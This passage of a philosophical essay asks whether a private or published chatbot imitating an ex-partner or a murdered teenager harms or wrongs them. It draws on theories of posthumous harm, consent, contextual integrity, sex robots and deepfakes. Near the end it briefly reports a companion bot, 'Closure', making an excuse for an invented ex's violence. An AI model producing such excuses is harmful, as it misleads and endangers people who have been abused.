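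The bot is more closely connected to the man than the cheek is to Confucius. It uses his name and habits, and the woman chose it because it was supposed to be him. Parfit also counts a wish not to be deceived as a wish about one's own life, even if the person never discovers the deception. A wish not to be imitated also concerns how other people treat the person, so it seems reasonable to count it too, especially if the bot is made from messages he wrote. The case is weaker if she invented everything, because his wish is then closer to a wish that she not think about him in a certain way.

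Even a wish about one's own life may be too slight to matter. Feinberg held that wanting something strongly is not enough to give a person an interest in it. Few football fans without a bet on the game have an interest in their team's victory, however much they want it. An interest of this kind requires a stable, deep-rooted want that the person can reasonably hope to fulfil and can influence by their own efforts. Most people's dislike of being copied by an ex is probably closer to the fan's desire. But a woman who has moved house and changed her number to escape a stalker has worked for years to keep him out of her life. If he makes a bot of her, he could defeat an aim she has organised much of her life around.

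Heathwood mentions a similar approach, on which defeating a person's aims harms them but defeating their other desires may not. A man who asked his girlfriend never to make a chatbot of him, and to delete his messages after the break-up, has such an aim because he acted to get what he wanted, unlike a man who would merely have disliked the idea.

Most exes have probably never formed a wish about being imitated by a bot. Parfit thought a desire theory should also consider what people would prefer in alternative lives that were open to them. So we could ask which of two otherwise identical lives the man would choose if he knew all about both, one with the undiscovered bot and one without it. He would quite possibly choose the one without it, but his preference might be weak. How he would feel if he found the bot is a question about a third life, even though it could easily get a stronger answer.

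### A worse life or a worse-off person

Kagan's *Me and My Life* argues that philosophers have confused a person's being well off with that person's life going well. The distinction lets one accept part of Nagel's intuition without giving up the experience requirement. On this view, the betrayed man's life went badly because it was full of false friends, although he himself was no worse off. Likewise, the bot would belong in a complete biography of the ex-boyfriend, and this might mean that his life went slightly worse without his being worse off on any day.

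In *Death as a fact of life*, Sušnik applies the distinction to death and argues that it is not bad for the dead but can be bad for their lives. Someone who takes the same view of the bot will conclude that it passes the harm-based criterion of whether anyone is worse off.

People care about features of their lives that they do not expect to feel. A scientist may want her theory to be true, not just to die believing it. Under Kagan's distinction, she can have reason to care about this even if an undetected error does not injure her. This is a reply to the objection that a life can hardly get worse without getting worse for the person living it.

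### Harm to someone who has died

Parfit saw little difference between the exile who never learns that his children have failed and a father who dies before his children fail. He argued that if the failure is bad for the exile even though he never learns of it, it should also be bad for the dead father, because death only guarantees that he will never know. By the same reasoning, if the undiscovered bot harms a living man, a bot made after his death could harm him too.

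Unlike the ex-boyfriend, a murdered girl no longer exists when a stranger publishes a bot that imitates her, so it is harder to explain how the bot could harm her. Franchitti's *I Owe It to Her* quotes the philosopher George Pitcher, who asked how "so much dust" could be wronged.

As Hauskeller (2017) summarises it, Pitcher's answer was that the victim is the "ante-mortem" person, the one who used to be alive, not the dead one. If a man wants cremation and his family buries him, they harm the man who had that wish. On the usual form of this view, the harm dates from when he had the wish.

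This sounds as though the burial causes something in the past. Heathwood replies with the example of a smoker who announces that today's cigarette is her last. If she smokes again in five years, today's cigarette was not her last, but the later one has not changed anything in the past. In the same way, whether a wish about the future is frustrated depends on what happens later.

Feinberg first suggested, in the 1970s, that a person's interests could themselves be harmed after the person had died. By 1984, he had rejected this idea because it treated each interest as "a little person in its own right", and he adopted a view like Pitcher's. He now held that it had been true all along that the person's interest would be defeated, even though nobody could have known it then.

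Partridge had criticised an earlier version of Feinberg's argument in 1981. He argued that an interest requires someone who stands to gain or lose, and that this person no longer exists after death. He also argued that nothing that happens now can change a completed life. He recognised that his position also committed him to denying that a slander harms living people if it never affects them. He would therefore have to say that neither the woman's bot nor the murdered girl's bot harms the person it imitates, although he thought that people could still wrong the dead.

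Joan Callahan objected that if the harm occurs while the victim is alive, whoever causes it seems to be to blame before doing anything. On Pitcher's view, a nineteen-year-old who publishes a bot of a girl murdered twenty years ago would have harmed her before he was born. Heathwood endorses Raymond Belliotti's reply that blame can begin with the act even if the harm occurred earlier. This reply makes Pitcher's view coherent, though still rather strange.

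Walter Ott, in Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead*, criticised Pitcher's definition of harm as something contrary to a person's interests because it implies that nobody can break up with anyone without harming them. On that definition, the boyfriend harmed the woman by leaving, probably more than her bot harmed him. Feinberg avoids this problem by requiring that harm involve wrongful conduct, but anyone who adopts his solution must explain what is wrongful about the bot.

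A more serious difficulty is that people change their minds. Heathwood cites the philosopher Richard Brandt, whose son, at six, wanted to celebrate his own fiftieth birthday on a roller coaster. If the son no longer wants this at fifty, he seems to lose nothing by staying at home. The dead no longer want anything, so perhaps their old wishes do not count either. Defenders of posthumous harm answer that some wishes are meant to hold even after the person has stopped having them. For example, nobody who wants to be cremated wants it only on condition that they still want it after they die. But even if Brandt's son had insisted at six that his wish should stand whatever he thought at fifty, it would still seem odd to count it.

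David Boonin's later defence of posthumous harm in *Dead Wrong* has three steps, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *David Boonin's Book "Dead Wrong"* (2019). An act can wrongfully harm a living person without affecting their conscious experience. If so, frustrating the person's desires is one way to do this. If that is so, an act can harm someone in this way after they have died. Timmerman (2022), in *David Boonin*, quotes his thesis as covering acts that make things worse for a person or make their life "go less well for them". Kagan would separate being badly off from having a life that goes badly, so he could challenge the claim that frustrating a person's desires harms the person.

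### A teenager with no wish about chatbots

In a hypothetical case, a seventeen-year-old girl was murdered before anyone could have foreseen such chatbots, as Jennifer Crecente was at eighteen. She had no wish either way about being imitated. A stranger now publishes a bot with her name and school photo.

Pitcher, Boonin and the later Feinberg would have to find some broader desire or interest that the bot defeats. She may well have wanted people not to lie about her or laugh at her, and that wish may not have been limited to her lifetime. A bot that mocks her, or attributes to her opinions she despised, could then harm the girl who had that wish, while one that politely helps strangers with their homework under her name might not. Feinberg's earlier view leads to much the same distinction, except that the harm would be to her surviving interest rather than the girl herself.

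If she would have objected to the bot only after somebody explained chatbots to her, then making it did not go against a wish she actually had. It is also hard to know whether she would have objected. Some teenagers would hate the idea and others would be flattered, and her parents and the bot's maker might guess differently.

On Partridge and Callahan's view, the bot can harm the parents and friends of the person it imitates, but not the person herself. They would say the same even if she had foreseen chatbots and left a signed letter forbidding them.

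Barbara Baum Levenbook, who defends the possibility of posthumous harm in *Welfare and Harm After Death*, offers the view that best fits a girl with no relevant wish. As Heathwood explains, she holds that degradation is bad for a person in itself. She argues, by analogy with the sexual abuse of a woman in a coma, that sexually abusing a corpse degrades the dead person. Someone who accepts this might say that a bot offering sexual role-play as the murdered girl degrades her too. The comparison is imperfect because a corpse is the person's body, while the bot has only the girl's name and picture. The argument also would not cover a bot that harmlessly helps with homework.

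This approach makes it harder to say when the harm occurs. Pitcher can date the harm to when the girl had the wish, but if she never had one, no particular day of her life seems right. One could say the harm has no date, but Heathwood finds it ad hoc to say this only about the dead, since ridicule of a living person seems to harm them when it happens.

### How much harm could it be?

To call the woman's undiscovered bot harmful to her ex, a reader has to accept four premises:

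1. Something can be bad for a person without making any difference to their experience.
2. A defeated desire can be bad in this way, or certain treatment can, such as betrayal or degradation.
3. This bot defeats a desire that counts, or treats him in such a way.
4. The result is a harm to him, and not only a flaw in his life.

In the murdered girl's case, the reader must also accept that something can be bad for a person after they die. Philosophers have argued mostly about the general premises, but the third may be false more often in practice. If the ex had no wish about being imitated, and the woman used a bot made from public facts to say a kind goodbye, even someone who agrees with Nagel would find it hard to say what was bad for the ex.

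Someone who accepts all the premises can still think the harm is small. On some of the desire theories Parfit discusses, an unfulfilled desire counts according to its strength, so a mild dislike of being copied would not count for much. The bot is also a minor part of the man's life. A husband whose wife is secretly unfaithful is wrong about a central part of his life, whereas the woman's bot concerns a relationship that had already ended. Heathwood notes Aristotle's view that events after people's deaths harm them much less than similar events during their lives.

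It is also unclear whether past harms should affect present decisions. Parfit imagined a patient who does not know whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour tomorrow, and who will not remember the surgery in either case. Most people in his position would hope that the surgery was already over, even though that would mean they had suffered more. If harms matter less once they are past, a harm that belongs to the murdered girl's lifetime might give a chatbot's maker little reason to stop today. But Heathwood doubts that people should discount harms in someone else's past this way, or that the discount applies to harms nobody feels.

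The earlier calculation about 1,000 private bots can include a small unfelt harm. If a share *q* of the exes each suffer *u* units of this harm, the net benefit becomes *N*(*B* − *pS* − *qu*). With the invented figures and a 2 per cent chance of discovery, the balance was +1,000. It falls to +400 if 60 per cent of the exes each suffer one unit of unfelt harm. With the same unfelt harm but no chance of discovery, the balance is +2,400, and it becomes negative only if *u* exceeds five units (*B*/*q*).

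A reader who still thinks the bots are morally wrong could argue that *u* is larger than this, or that the makers' comfort should not offset it. But a large *u* would be hard to defend for a man who hardly cared whether anyone imitated him and never noticed that someone did.

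## Can it be wrong without consent even if nobody is harmed?

While a man is at work, a stranger lets himself into the man's house, naps in his bed and leaves. The stranger doesn't break or take anything, and the man never finds out. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein used this example in *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006) to argue that Mill's harm principle, read narrowly, misses a familiar class of wrongs that most liberals would want the law to prohibit. He proposed a "sovereignty principle" instead, based on the idea that each person has a sphere in which they answer only to themselves. On this view, the stranger wrongs the man because the man gets to decide who sleeps in his bed.

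A defender of the harm-based criterion could reply that people who enter strangers' houses usually cause trouble. That may justify a law against trespass, but it does not explain what this man could complain about, since this stranger caused none. They could also say that the nap harmed the man by setting back his interest in deciding who enters his house. But if violating a right is enough for harm, whether an undiscovered bot harms the ex-boyfriend depends on whether he has a right to stop people imitating him.

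The man's complaint is convincing because the bed is his. Ripstein later wrote of people's "authority" over their bodies and property. John Gardner, in *Ripstein on Private Authority*, accepted that an owner's decision settles what others may do with such things, even when the owner chooses unwisely. The ex-boyfriend's pet names and his habit of dodging questions are neither part of his body nor his property in any ordinary sense. Anyone who thinks the bot wronged him must either show that he has similar authority over these traits or explain the wrong in some other way.

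### Lancaster's argument about sex robots

In 2021, the philosopher Karen Lancaster argued that making a sex robot of a real person without their consent is wrong even if it does no harm. She considered robots that look almost exactly like a particular woman but can hold only simple conversations. To set social harms aside, she imagined a man alone on a desert island who builds a sex robot of nobody in particular and dies in the fire that destroys it. His robot cannot affect how anyone treats women, so any wrong in making it would have to lie in the act itself.

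Lancaster first had to settle when a robot represents someone. Alan builds a robot of his imaginary ideal woman, and Bob builds one of Cara, whom he knows. By chance, the two robots are identical. According to Lancaster, only Bob's represents Cara, because only Bob was trying to copy her. She took the idea from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who argued that an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill has not drawn Churchill.

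Lancaster's test is harder to apply when outsiders don't know what the maker intended. Kozlovski and Makhortykh recall that OpenAI asked the actress Scarlett Johansson in 2024 for permission to use her voice in ChatGPT. She declined, but one of ChatGPT's voices still sounded uncannily like her. Under Lancaster's test, the resemblance alone does not make it a copy of Johansson. The bot of Jennifer Crecente is an easier case because whoever made it had chosen her name and photo, even though its profile was wrong about her career. Lancaster's definition also requires the robot to look like the person, but requiring chatbots to resemble the person would exclude many poor copies that relatives object to.

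Lancaster's main argument compares two men. Roy asks his acquaintance Katie whether he may make a sex robot of her, and she agrees. Fred asks Jane the same thing, and she tells him not to, but he makes one anyway. Both men then use the robots for sex. She concluded that Roy does nothing wrong in itself, while Fred wrongs Jane whatever the consequences.

This conclusion rests on two premises. The first is that making such a robot is a sexual act directed at the person it represents. Fred can do this without touching Jane, just as someone can make a pornographic deepfake of a person they have never met. Lancaster also imagined someone making lifelike drawings of her and stabbing them. This would be aimed at her in a way that stabbing pictures of an invented character would not. The second premise is that a sexual act directed at a person requires that person's consent. In Lancaster's example,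 a man rapes an unconscious woman, who is not injured and never learns of it. He has clearly wronged her, and Lancaster attributed the wrong to the lack of consent.

She used the idea of objectification to explain why consent matters so much. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum listed seven ways of treating a person as an object, and Rae Langton added three. Nussbaum thought objectification can be harmless or even "wonderful", but becomes wrong when one person uses another merely as a means. Roy shows that Katie's wishes count when he asks for her consent. The table's two robot columns follow Lancaster's assessment, and the last column applies the same list to the woman's chatbot of her ex-boyfriend.

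| The person is treated as | Robot, with consent | Robot, after a refusal | Chatbot of an ex who was never asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lacking autonomy | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Lacking agency | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Interchangeable with others | No | No | Probably not: she wants him in particular |
| Lacking boundaries | Arguably | Yes | Depends on the use |
| Something to own | Arguably | Yes | Arguably |
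| Having no feelings that matter | No | Yes | Depends on the use |
| A body | Yes | Yes | No |
| An appearance | Yes | Yes | Not without a picture |
| Unable to speak | No | Yes | Arguably: the bot speaks in his place |

Lancaster found about five of the ten features in Roy's case and nine in Fred's. But she did not say how many must be present for someone to be objectified, so the list is not enough to decide a mixed case like the chatbot.

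Lancaster also answered several objections. Nobody can wrong a robot, since it is an object, but Fred can still wrong Jane. Portrait painters also use people's looks, but doing so is not always wrong. Some might condemn Katie's robot as well as Jane's, but Lancaster thought this went too far because it would also condemn a long-distance couple who agree to talk through robots of themselves. To those who think every sex robot wrongs women as a group, she replied that Fred's would wrong Jane in an additional way.

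Her first premise is the weaker one. The rapist in her example uses the woman's body, but Fred does not use Jane's. The comparison with deepfakes will not persuade someone who doubts that a deepfake seen only by its maker wrongs its subject. The stabbed drawings show that an act can be aimed at someone who is absent, but not that it requires their permission. A man who stabs a drawing of his boss is being hostile, but few people would say he needed his boss's permission. Lancaster needs sexual acts to require permission even though hostile ones do not, and she relies mainly on the reader's intuition that they do.

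### From robots to chatbots

Jane refused, but most people whom chatbots imitate never get the chance. Some of the features Lancaster found in Fred's conduct depend on Jane's refusal. Fred silences Jane by ignoring her protest, and he crosses a boundary she has drawn. The ex-boyfriend has not protested or drawn any boundary. Lancaster could reply that the unconscious woman did not refuse either, and that in sexual matters silence means no. But people are free to describe an ex to a friend if the ex has said nothing about it. Lancaster's argument therefore covers people who were never asked only if making the bot is an act for which silence means no.

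It also matters why the maker did not ask. If the woman didn't ask because she expected her ex to say no, her position is much like Fred's, since she acted against what she believed her ex wanted. If her ex had blocked her number, she could not have asked him, but being unable to ask would hardly count as permission.

Lancaster's argument also depends on the robot being sexual. She thought that making a non-sexual robot of someone without their consent could plausibly be wrong too, but less clearly so. She compared photographing a woman having sex with photographing a woman having lunch, both without consent. The first is clearly wrong, but she was not sure the second is wrong at all. A chatbot that a woman uses to say goodbye seems closer to the lunch photograph.

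On the other hand, chatbots copy personality, which sex robots leave out. Lancaster noted that a woman's personality, interests and sense of humour seem unimportant to someone making a sex robot of her. *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people*, by Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, describes digital duplicates as simulations of individual minds, which can reproduce signs of a person's psychology, values and communication style. Some people would find this more intrusive than a copy of their face. But this complaint differs from Lancaster's, and the rule that sex requires consent doesn't support it.

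Lancaster's argument applies more directly if the maker uses the chatbot for sexual role-play. She left open whether it is wrong to make other sexual products, such as dolls and realistic art, without consent. She was more troubled by robots because they come closer to sex with the real person. A text chat is further from that than a robot is, but unlike a picture, it responds to the user. An app that also generates explicit images of the imitated person comes closer than text alone.

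Lancaster treated making and using a robot as a single act, because it would be odd to agree to the creation of a sex robot but not to its use. But a chatbot has many more uses than a sex robot. A man might let his girlfriend make a bot of him so she can practise for a job interview, and she might use it for sexual chats after they break up. He agreed to let her make the bot, but not to this use of it.

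### Consent to the use of messages

A woman who makes a persona skill from her ex's messages may need two kinds of consent, one to represent him and one to use what he wrote. She can do either without the other. If she invents everything about him, she represents him without using his messages. If she uses his messages to give a fictional detective his way of talking, she does not represent him on Lancaster's test.

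Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps with the second kind. It describes a flow of information by who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and the terms on which it is shared. Each setting has its own norms for these. A doctor may pass a patient's test results to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer, even if the employer would do nothing with them.

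In the invented exchange of ten messages, the boyfriend told his girlfriend that his sister had stopped taking her medication. He presumably expected her to keep it to herself. If the girlfriend uploads the chat to a companion service, she shares this information with the company without his or his sister's consent. The upload itself is the breach, even if no employee ever reads the file. This resembles the unnoticed nap, except that the sister can complain as well.

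If the woman runs the model on her own computer, the information reaches nobody new, because she already had the messages. Before these tools existed, people could hardly have had any understanding about using messages this way, which weakens the objection that he wrote his for her to read and not so that a machine could answer in his place. Contextual integrity is therefore a better objection to uploading the messages than to making the bot.

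The norms may also change. Wellyanto and colleagues note that commercial assistants now connect to people's private message archives. The strongest public objection to one such release was that the people at the other end of the conversations had never agreed to it. In ten years, a boyfriend may expect his girlfriend's assistant to read what he sends her. Nissenbaum accepts that a new flow of information can be justified, even against existing norms, if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. But couples confide in each other partly because they expect discretion, and it is hard to see how uploading an ex's confidences would help couples confide. If everyone did it, people might write more guardedly, though a single undiscovered bot would not have that effect.

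In *Clones in the Machine*, Brooke (2025) criticises a study that downloaded the histories of more than 10,000 social media users and simulated those users to see how misinformation spreads. The ethics board had decided that explicit consent was unnecessary because the data were public. Brooke objects that a replica differs from the data behind it because it simulates what the user would do next. The replica may also fail to reflect the difference between what people say about politics in a private group and in a public thread.

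Brooke is writing about academic research, but the point also applies to a bot made from an ex's posts on Weibo. The fact that the posts were public may be a good reason not to ask before reading or even analysing them, but it does not show that the ex would have agreed to a bot that speaks as him.

### Accounts based on dignity

The dignitary objection does not depend on the ex-boyfriend owning his way of talking. Secret watching is a useful comparison. Suppose a neighbour hides a camera in a man's kitchen and watches him sing while he cooks. The man never finds out, and the neighbour never tells anyone. One common explanation of why this is wrong is that the neighbour has secretly changed the man's situation. The man thinks he is singing to himself, so he cannot decide whether to sing for an audience. On this view, the neighbour fails to respect him as someone who chooses what to do in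 light of his circumstances.

This explanation fits a bot of a current partner. A man who texts his girlfriend every day, unaware that she adds each message to a bot of him, is in much the same position as the man in the kitchen. The explanation fits the ex-boyfriend less well, because his girlfriend built the bot after he had left. When he wrote the messages, she was his only reader and there was no bot, so he was not mistaken about his situation.

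Danaher and Nyholm, who proposed the test for "digital duplicates" described earlier, see the copying itself as the problem. They argue that a person's memories, beliefs, voice and appearance are at least part of that person's identity, so a duplicate copies part of the person as well as data. Brooke similarly regards people's digital traces as extensions of themselves. This may explain why a chatbot of someone can feel more invasive than a leaked list of facts about them.

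But copying a trait does not take it away. The ex-boyfriend can still joke when he is worried, whereas the man in Ripstein's example could not have had his bed to himself while someone else napped in it. Some of the traits are also not his alone. The couple may have come up with their pet names together, and he may have picked up his favourite jokes from a friend. If the copy wrongs him, it must be because he should have a say in what others do with these traits, and calling them part of his identity does not yet show that he should.

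Kant's rule against using people merely as a means helps explain why the dignitary objection is stronger against using a bot to humiliate someone than against using one to say goodbye. A woman who makes a bot of her ex beg, and enjoys it because the bot represents him, expresses contempt for him, while a woman who uses the bot to say goodbye may still think of him as someone who had his own reasons for leaving.

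What counts as contempt depends partly on convention. Danaher and Nyholm point out that paying strangers to mourn at a parent's funeral can seem disrespectful, yet in some cultures, including modern Taiwan, it shows respect. Keeping a bot of an ex may one day seem as ordinary as keeping old letters, though it is harder to imagine a convention that would make the begging bot respectful.

### Danaher and Nyholm's conditions

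Danaher and Nyholm wanted conditions that people with very different moral views could accept. They were responding partly to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had called for a ban on "counterfeit people". The duplicates they think meet their conditions include a chatbot of Dennett, which other researchers made with his consent.

Their standard of consent is demanding. The person must know who is copying them and why, should be able to try out the duplicate before anyone else uses it, and may withdraw consent at any time. A new use requires new consent. An influencer could manage this with the company that runs her chatbot, but two people who have broken up would have to stay in touch about the bot when both might want no contact.

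The woman's bot does not meet this condition, but it largely meets the others. It comforts her, and it misleads no third party. Danaher and Nyholm also exclude situations that call for the real person, such as a husband listening to his wife after work, but her ex no longer owes her his company. They expect that limiting risks will be the hardest requirement to meet, since digital files are easy to copy and hard to destroy. In the case of an undiscovered bot, though, the files never leak. If she used the bot to humiliate him, her enjoyment might not count as a benefit, because Danaher and Nyholm require the benefit to have a value that can be endorsed from an objective standpoint.

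The woman's bot fails the consent condition, but that alone does not make it wrong, since Danaher and Nyholm say some conditions might be relaxed in certain contexts. They add that duplicates can be more or less permissible, so under their principle her bot falls somewhere between permissible and impermissible.

Danaher and Nyholm consider whether requiring consent is too strict for private bots. The objection is that people may pin a picture of their boss to the bedroom door and throw darts at it, so they should also be allowed to make a duplicate of the boss for the same purpose. Danaher and Nyholm reply that the duplicate would be difficult to keep private. They also think that re-creating someone's identity is different in kind from throwing darts at a picture, at least because it requires more personal data. The first reply is about the risk of discovery, so it does not apply to a bot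 that nobody discovers. The point about data hardly applies to a bot made from a nickname and three adjectives, though it does apply to one made from four years of messages.

For the dead, Danaher and Nyholm recommend getting consent before the person dies. Where that is impossible, they suggest a waiting period, perhaps about 70 years by analogy with copyright. On that schedule, nobody should make a bot of Jennifer Crecente until about 2076. After the waiting period, they think anyone may be duplicated, though they allow that there may be exceptions and treat 70 years as a rough figure. In their view, even a bot of John Stuart Mill that argued for the subjection of women would be insensitive but not strictly impermissible. But the analogy with copyright gives little reason to think that people's interest in their likeness fades at the same rate as their interest in their books.

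Tech Policy Press' *Digital twins demand a new social contract* proposes combining these conditions with enforceable legal rights. That could help people who know about their duplicates, but the ex-boyfriend could not enforce a right against a bot he had never heard of.

### Biography, satire and gossip

If representing someone always required their consent, a politician could block an unflattering biography, and a woman could not tell her sister how her ex had behaved unless he agreed. Anyone who thinks imitating a person with a chatbot requires consent must therefore explain how it differs from biography, satire and gossip.

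The difference may be the source of the material. A biographer doesn't need permission to use court records, but should probably ask the author of private love letters before printing them. Gossiping about a man's behaviour at a party is less wrong than repeating what he said in confidence. A rule against betraying confidences would apply to biographers, gossips and makers of persona skills, and would still allow most biography and gossip. But it would not apply to a bot made without any private material.

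A bot that imitates someone speaks as that person, whereas biographers and gossips speak about them. Satirists also speak as their subjects, but a satirist chooses each line, expects the audience to recognise the exaggeration, and usually targets something the person did in public. A published bot of a private individual says things that nobody has checked, to strangers who cannot tell what is exaggerated. This is a good reason to require consent before publishing such a bot, but a weak one for requiring it when only the maker talks to the bot.

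Unlike a biography, a bot also takes over the person's part in a relationship. The woman wants an apology that her ex is entitled to refuse. One could say that she has helped herself to something he withheld, much as the stranger helped himself to the bed. But she has only an imitation of an apology, and she knows that her ex still has not apologised and can go on refusing.

A critic of Lancaster could make the same point about Jane, who has not had sex with Fred. Lancaster would have to reply that people's authority over sex extends to realistic imitations of it, even if their authority over apologies does not. Many people would agree because they regard sexual privacy as special, but her argument mostly assumes this claim.

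Gardner's discussion of property suggests a way to decide how far such authority should extend. He argues that giving owners wide authority can be worthwhile, even though some will be wasteful or cruel, if people treat things better under that system than under the alternatives. But such authority needs limits, and some decisions may be too important to leave to the owner.

A right over one's likeness could have a similar basis. People could use it to suppress criticism if it covered every representation. Limiting it to confidences, sexual imitation and published bots of private individuals would protect much of what people care about while barely restricting biographers and satirists. If it also covered a private goodbye bot made from a few adjectives, the ex would have control over what the woman does alone and would gain very little.

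This approach uses consequences to decide which rights people should have, but violating one of those rights can be wrong even when that particular violation has no bad consequences. If a woman's ex has a right to her discretion, she wrongs him by uploading his secrets even if no harm results.

How much a refusal matters also depends on the limits of the right. A man cannot make it wrong for his ex to talk about him just by telling her not to, because that decision is not his. If he also has no authority over a private bot made from a few adjectives, his refusal does not by itself make the bot wrong. It still gives her a reason not to make one, since going ahead would show how little she cares about his wishes. If she had promised not to, she would also be breaking her word. Similarly, Jane's refusal settles whether Fred may make the robot only if that decision was hers.

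## How does a bot differ from a fantasy, an unsent letter or a novel?

Nobody needs permission to imagine a conversation with an ex. The woman in the example can picture her former boyfriend apologising, give him lines he would never say, and change the ending until she likes it. He might dislike this if he knew, but a right to forbid it would give him control over her thoughts. The strongest defence of her bot is that, as long as it stays hidden, it only helps her imagine the conversation, much as a sketch helps someone who cannot picture a room. It would be odd to deny people with poor imaginations a comfort that people with vivid ones already have.

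### The pervert's dilemma

In 2020, the philosopher Carl Öhman raised a similar problem about deepfake pornography and called it the "pervert's dilemma". In his example, someone makes a pornographic deepfake from a video that another person has posted, knowing that this person would disapprove. The technology guarantees that the person never finds out and that nobody else can obtain the deepfake. Öhman thought most people would still condemn the maker, though he had no data on this. Few would condemn the maker for a vivid sexual fantasy about the same person. But the following three claims cannot all be true:

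1. Making the deepfake without the person's consent is wrong.
2. Having a private sexual fantasy about the person without their consent is normally not wrong.
3. If the deepfake is certain to stay hidden, it does not differ from the fantasy in any way that matters morally.

Öhman rejected two obvious ways to distinguish a deepfake from a fantasy morally. A deepfake may take work to make, but work would not make a fantasy any worse, and a deepfake made with one click would seem no better. A deepfake is also a material object, but he could not see why that should matter if nobody can share it.

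Comparing the woman's bot with an imagined conversation raises the same dilemma. If she uses the bot to say goodbye, she can escape the dilemma fairly easily by denying that the bot is wrong, since fewer people would insist that it is. If she makes the bot beg, that denial is less convincing, but imagining her ex begging is also less innocent. Some philosophers hold that a fantasy can be wrong when it feeds a wrong desire, and a woman who spent every evening imagining her ex begging might deserve that criticism even if she had never used a chatbot.

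Öhman's own solution was to consider the practice as well as the single act. He concluded that making the hidden deepfake, taken alone, is no worse than having the fantasy. But these deepfakes are made and watched mostly by men and depict mostly women, and together they help to reduce women to sexual objects, although no single video does so. The criticism does not apply to sexual fantasies because having them is not a gendered practice in the same way, although the content of some fantasies may be objectionable.

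The factual part of this argument has some support. Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, cites a count by the security company Deeptrace in which 96 per cent of deepfakes were pornographic and 99 per cent of those used women's faces. But Benn points out that harm to women as a group does not explain what complaint the particular woman in a deepfake could have. Öhman's answer also accepts that the hidden deepfake, taken alone, is as permissible as the fantasy. If the same is true of an undiscovered bot, the boyfriend has no complaint of his own.

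Öhman's approach would also apply to sexual bots if their makers were mostly men imitating women they knew. It is harder to apply to non-sexual bots of exes. Nobody has shown that these degrade a particular group, or even whether more men or women make them. They might cause a different harm, for example if people came to treat an ex's silence as a technical problem to get around. This is speculation, and the bots might also spare some exes late-night messages.

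Another difficulty is deciding which practices to group a bot with. The goodbye bot looks harmless when grouped with talking to photographs, but sinister when grouped with sexual deepfakes and stalkers' chatbots. Öhman held that the right grouping depends on the purpose of the question, but people who disagree about the bot will probably disagree about that purpose too.

### Differences between the bot and a daydream

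The woman's defence fails if her bot differs from an imagined conversation in a way that matters. One obvious difference is that a bot, unlike a daydream, consists of files, which can outlast the mood she made them in and may be found by somebody else. But this is the risk of discovery again, and it nearly disappears if she runs the bot offline and soon deletes it.

A company may also store the conversations and profit from keeping her attached to him, which no company can do with a daydream. This objection does not apply to a bot that runs offline either.

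If a woman makes a bot of her ex, it answers in words she did not choose, even if it runs offline. This may mislead her about him, but it does not seem enough to make the bot wrong. In a daydream, she writes both parts and usually knows it. The bot can surprise her, so she may take its answer as evidence about him. If it tells her that he left because he was bored, she may believe it, although the answer is only a guess. But if she asked an old friend of his what he would say, the friend would also be guessing, and few people would think the friend needs the ex's permission to answer.

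An offline bot may also use messages the ex wrote. Benn's argument about deepfakes suggests why this could matter. She holds that an image can be "of" someone either because it looks like them or because it has a material connection to them. A photograph has this connection because it records light from the person, so a photograph of someone's feet is a photograph of that person even if nobody could tell whose feet they are.

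Editing does not necessarily break this connection. Victorian studios routinely removed freckles and slimmed waists in portraits, and a phone can now apply a filter before it takes the picture. Benn accepts that the connection may be lost at some point, perhaps when another image takes its skin colour from a single pixel of a photograph. But she finds no line between photographs and deepfakes sharp enough to justify requiring consent for one and not the other. Making a sexual photograph of someone requires their consent, so she concludes that making a sexual deepfake does too.

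By analogy, a bot built from four years of the boyfriend's messages has a material connection to him, and a bot built from three adjectives does not. But that connection alone cannot create a need for consent. The woman's memories of him are also traces that he left, and she may use those as she likes. She may also reread his messages. Benn's argument requires consent only for certain uses of the image. Pornography is her main example, and she suggests that advertisements and fake political speeches may be others. The argument therefore fits a sexual chatbot made from an ex's messages fairly well, but it does not establish that a private goodbye also requires consent.

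Benn and Öhman disagree about whether a hidden deepfake needs consent, partly because they begin with different comparisons. Öhman begins with fantasies, which need no consent, and finds no relevant difference between a fantasy and an isolated deepfake. Benn begins with photographs, which do need consent, and finds no sharp line between them and deepfakes.

A chatbot made from the boyfriend's messages is close to a recording of him when it repeats "ok bean. sleep", and closer to the woman's fantasy when it produces an apology he never made. He has a better claim to control the use of words he wrote than of words the bot invented, though the invented apology would probably bother him more.

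### Unsent letters and empty chairs

An unsent letter to an ex shares several of the features that make the bot seem wrong. It can last for decades, somebody may find it, and the writer may quote her ex's messages to answer them. Hardly anyone thinks she needs his permission to write it, so these features alone cannot make the bot wrong.

An unsent letter gets no reply, whereas a bot imitating an ex generates replies under his name. Some people may want a bot only for what a letter can also do. The user who told Zhang how good it felt to say what had gone unsaid might have been served just as well by a letter.

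In some versions of the empty-chair exercise, the client also changes seats and answers as the imagined person. If the answer is an apology, the client knows they made it up, and the therapist can ask why it took that form. By contrast, the woman may have no way to tell where her bot's apology came from.

Some clinicians already use a more realistic version of the exercise. Mulert (2026) describes therapy in which a patient confronts a deepfake avatar of the person who abused them, while the therapist controls the avatar's replies. Like an imitation bot, the avatar copies a real person, presumably without that person's consent, and answers in words the patient did not choose. Mulert thinks the therapy may be acceptable because its whole setting is meant to help the survivor heal and regain a sense of control.

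Few people would give the abuser a veto over this therapy. If they are right, imitating a living person without consent is not always wrong, even when the likeness is realistic. The boyfriend's case may differ, because an abuser has arguably lost any claim to be asked, while a man who merely ended a relationship has not. The therapist also chooses each reply for the patient's benefit. When a reporter tested Closure with an invented violent ex, nobody was choosing the replies that way, and the bot made an excuse for the violence.

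### A novel about a former girlfriend

Novelists write about former lovers, often without asking them. In *Esra*, a German novel published in spring 2003, an author called Adam describes his relationship with Esra, an actress. Her domineering mother and the needs of her seriously ill daughter help drive the couple apart. Lamprecht-Weißenborn (2007) reports in *Federal Constitutional Court Arbitrating between Artistic Freedom and Right to Privacy* that the novelist's former girlfriend and her mother recognised themselves in the characters and took legal action.

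The novelist admitted that the relationship had inspired him, but maintained that the characters were fictional. The first version of the novel mentioned prizes that the two women had won. A later version replaced these with invented prizes, but the lower courts still banned the book because they found that people who knew the women could recognise them from many other details.

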